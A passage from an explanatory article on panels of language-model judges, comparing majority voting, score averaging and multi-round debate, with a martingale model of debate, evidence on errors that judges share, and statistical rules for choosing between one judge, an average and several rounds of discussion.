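| A central agent combines the answers, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| A central agent combines the answers, 5 rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |

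The vote had the best average with both models, but much of its lead came from one benchmark, simple arithmetic. On that benchmark, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time, against 76% after two rounds of exchange among all the judges. Across the other six benchmarks, the two methods were almost level for Qwen, at 73.2% and 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

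The difference between voting and debate was smaller for larger models. With Qwen2.5 32B, voting and two rounds of debate scored within half a point of each other on both benchmarks tested. When the smaller Qwen agents had different professional personas, debate scored up to 1.8 points higher than voting on medical questions but more than 13 points lower on school mathematics.

Only one of the seven benchmarks resembles judging. In it, models pick which of two responses people had labelled as more helpful or harmless. Both small models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, with or without debate, so this experiment is better evidence about answering questions than about judging. In Hu and colleagues' tests on judging tasks, discussion beat the vote more often than not.

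To explain their results, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The agent picks its answer at random, and the chance of each answer is, on average, its number divided by the total. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's number for every other agent it heard give that answer, and 1 to the number for its own answer.

Let S be the total of an agent's numbers and p its belief in the correct answer, so that the number for the correct answer is pS. If the agent hears m answers, and each is correct with probability p on average, its expected new belief is

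(pS + pm) / (S + m) = p

Under this model, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Debate may lead one panel to the truth and another away from it, but it doesn't help on average. For example, an agent with 3 of its 5 units on the correct answer has a belief of 0.6. If all five answers it hears are correct, the belief rises to 0.8, and if none are, it falls to 0.3.

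The theorem assumes that each agent hears from agents whose beliefs, on average, match its own. This is true if identical agents all hear one another, if no agent hears any other, or if the panel consists of separate groups of identical agents. Choi and colleagues show that the assumption can fail for three agents in a line or four in a ring. After an uneven first round, an agent's neighbours may be better or worse informed than it is.

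Those failures don't give identical agents a way to gain from a clever graph, though. In general, the expected new belief is

(S pᵢ + the sum of the beliefs of the agents heard) / (S + m)

which is DeGroot's averaging, with an own weight that grows every round. If everyone starts with the same belief, any average of those beliefs is the same number, so the expected accuracy stays put on every graph. If the agents differ, their average accuracy can rise, provided that the better ones have more influence.

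The theorem is about each agent's chance of being right, but a panel reports the majority's answer. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion makes them unanimous but leaves their individual accuracy at 60%, the majority is right only 60% of the time. The vote is more accurate when the judges err independently because those who are right can outvote those who are wrong, which can't happen when they all agree.

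Choi and colleagues describe the agents' measured accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds. That is true on most benchmarks, but on formal logic the Qwen agents fell from 49% to 40%. On arithmetic, they averaged 54% in the first round shown, whereas a single agent working alone scored 81%. The difference suggests that this round already includes one exchange. If so, the exchange greatly reduced accuracy, which the theorem doesn't predict.

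The model also leaves out the reasons for an answer. An agent adds 1 for every answer it hears, however good the argument behind it. The theorem therefore shows that counting answers again is useless, but it doesn't rule out that arguments help.

The researchers also used the answer key to lock any agent's answer once it was correct. This raised average accuracy after five rounds, with every agent hearing all the others, from 70.8% to 82.9%. A real panel has no answer key, but the result suggests how accurate debate could be if agents never abandoned a correct answer. Two practical versions, in which agents either kept an answer that matched the majority or sometimes adopted the majority's answer, reached 75.2% and 75.8% respectively, still below the simple vote.

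Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the agents' final answers. With an extraction method from earlier work, debate scored 75.3% on school mathematics and voting scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

### When judges agree on the wrong thing

Voting or averaging can't remove errors that the judges share, and agreement among the judges doesn't reveal them. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 judges on answers in Indian languages. Its main comparison with human raters uses five of these judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on 1,182 answers that three people had each rated. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

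| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but the judges agreed much less with people. Someone who saw only the judges' scores would have no reason to suspect this gap. Most of it disappeared on task quality, which had requirements that a rater could verify.

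The comparison is fair because each correlation is between two individual raters. Comparing a judge with the mean of three people would make the judge look better, since a mean is less noisy than one person's score. On task quality, that change alone raises the correlation from 0.418 to 0.519.

The researchers also took a single average of the judges' scores, without any discussion, and this helped on every criterion. They measured its correlation with the mean of two people's scores and used the third person as a benchmark. On language quality, going from one judge to five raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.38, compared with 0.43 for the third person. On hallucinations, it rose from 0.29 to 0.41, compared with 0.44 for the third person. On task quality, the average of just two judges beat the third person.

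Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such judges would match the third person on the subjective criteria. Their extrapolation assumes that each added judge brings a constant fraction of the previous gain, which is too pessimistic. If r is the correlation for an average of k equally good and equally correlated judges, 1/r² is a linear function of 1/k. Extending that line from the reported figures to an unlimited number of judges gives correlations of about 0.44 for language quality and 0.47 for hallucinations. So a very large panel of these judges may do about as well as one person.

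Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, give an example of a shared mistake. A system was supposed to argue against a user who said that the Earth is round, but it agreed instead. Human annotators failed the response on all four criteria, while all six AI judges passed it on all four. Across the competition, the scores of two Claude judges correlated at 0.84 on average, and those of two GPT judges at 0.77. A statistical method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement produced the same ranking as a plain average, because it had no independent judge to learn from.

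Agreement can rise as accuracy falls. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), six judges graded AI agents' plans for using software tools, and a program supplied the reference grades. The judges' individual grades matched one another 79.1% of the time when they also saw a correct plan and 92.6% of the time when they didn't. But without the correct plan, their grades on hard tasks were further from the reference grades. The researchers attribute the extra agreement to the prompt, which made full marks the default.

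On hard tasks without the correct plan, the jury (the average of all six judges) scored 79.5% for closeness to the reference, and the best single judge, GPT-5.4, scored 79.8%. With the correct plan, the jury scored 82.5%, again about the same as the best judge. It beat the typical judge by about one point without the plan and one and a half with it. Averaging is therefore useful when a designer doesn't know which judge is best, but a designer who does know could use that judge alone and make five fewer calls.

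Averages do better when the aim is to rank models rather than to grade a single answer. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score one another's answers without discussion. A model's average score from its peers correlated at 0.90 with its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and at 0.87 on school mathematics. The models' scores for their own answers correlated at only 0.54 with accuracy on TruthfulQA. Each average covered hundreds of questions, which cancelled out much of the noise in single verdicts.

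### Choosing between one judge, one average and several rounds

To choose between a shared verdict and a vote, the designer needs a sample of work with scores they trust, from people or from a program. A few hundred items are enough to detect large differences. Every judge first scores the sample alone, and the designer subtracts each judge's average error to correct for strictness.

**Use one judge** if the others are much noisier or make the same mistakes. Let k be the standard deviation of a second judge's error divided by that of the best judge, and ρ the correlation between their errors. A plain average of the two beats the best judge alone only if

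k² + 2ρk < 3

If two judges' errors are independent, the equal average of their scores is less noisy than the better judge's score alone as long as the other judge's errors have a standard deviation less than 1.73 times as large. This limit falls to 1.30 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.11 when the correlation is 0.8.

**A single average or vote** makes sense if several judges pass this test, with an average for scores and a vote for labels. Equal weights are a sensible start, and weights based on measured accuracy are worth using only if they do better on items that the designer didn't use to set them. A single average or vote also makes sense when no trusted scores exist, because the designer then can't tell whether discussion improved the verdicts or only made them more alike.

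Several rounds are justified only if discussion is more accurate than the average or vote of the same judges' first scores. The designer can test this by counting the items on which exactly one of the two methods is right. If discussion is right on 28 of these and wrong on 12, the difference is 16. If the methods were equally accurate, the difference would have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3, so 16 is good evidence for discussion. A split of 22 to 18 is not good evidence, because a difference of 4 could easily arise by chance. The no-peer control shows whether the gain comes from the discussion.

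If the gain comes from faults that one judge finds and the others miss, the panel may not need to reach consensus. Each judge can list the faults it found, a program or a separate judge can check them, and the panel's judges can then rescore the work without seeing each other's scores.
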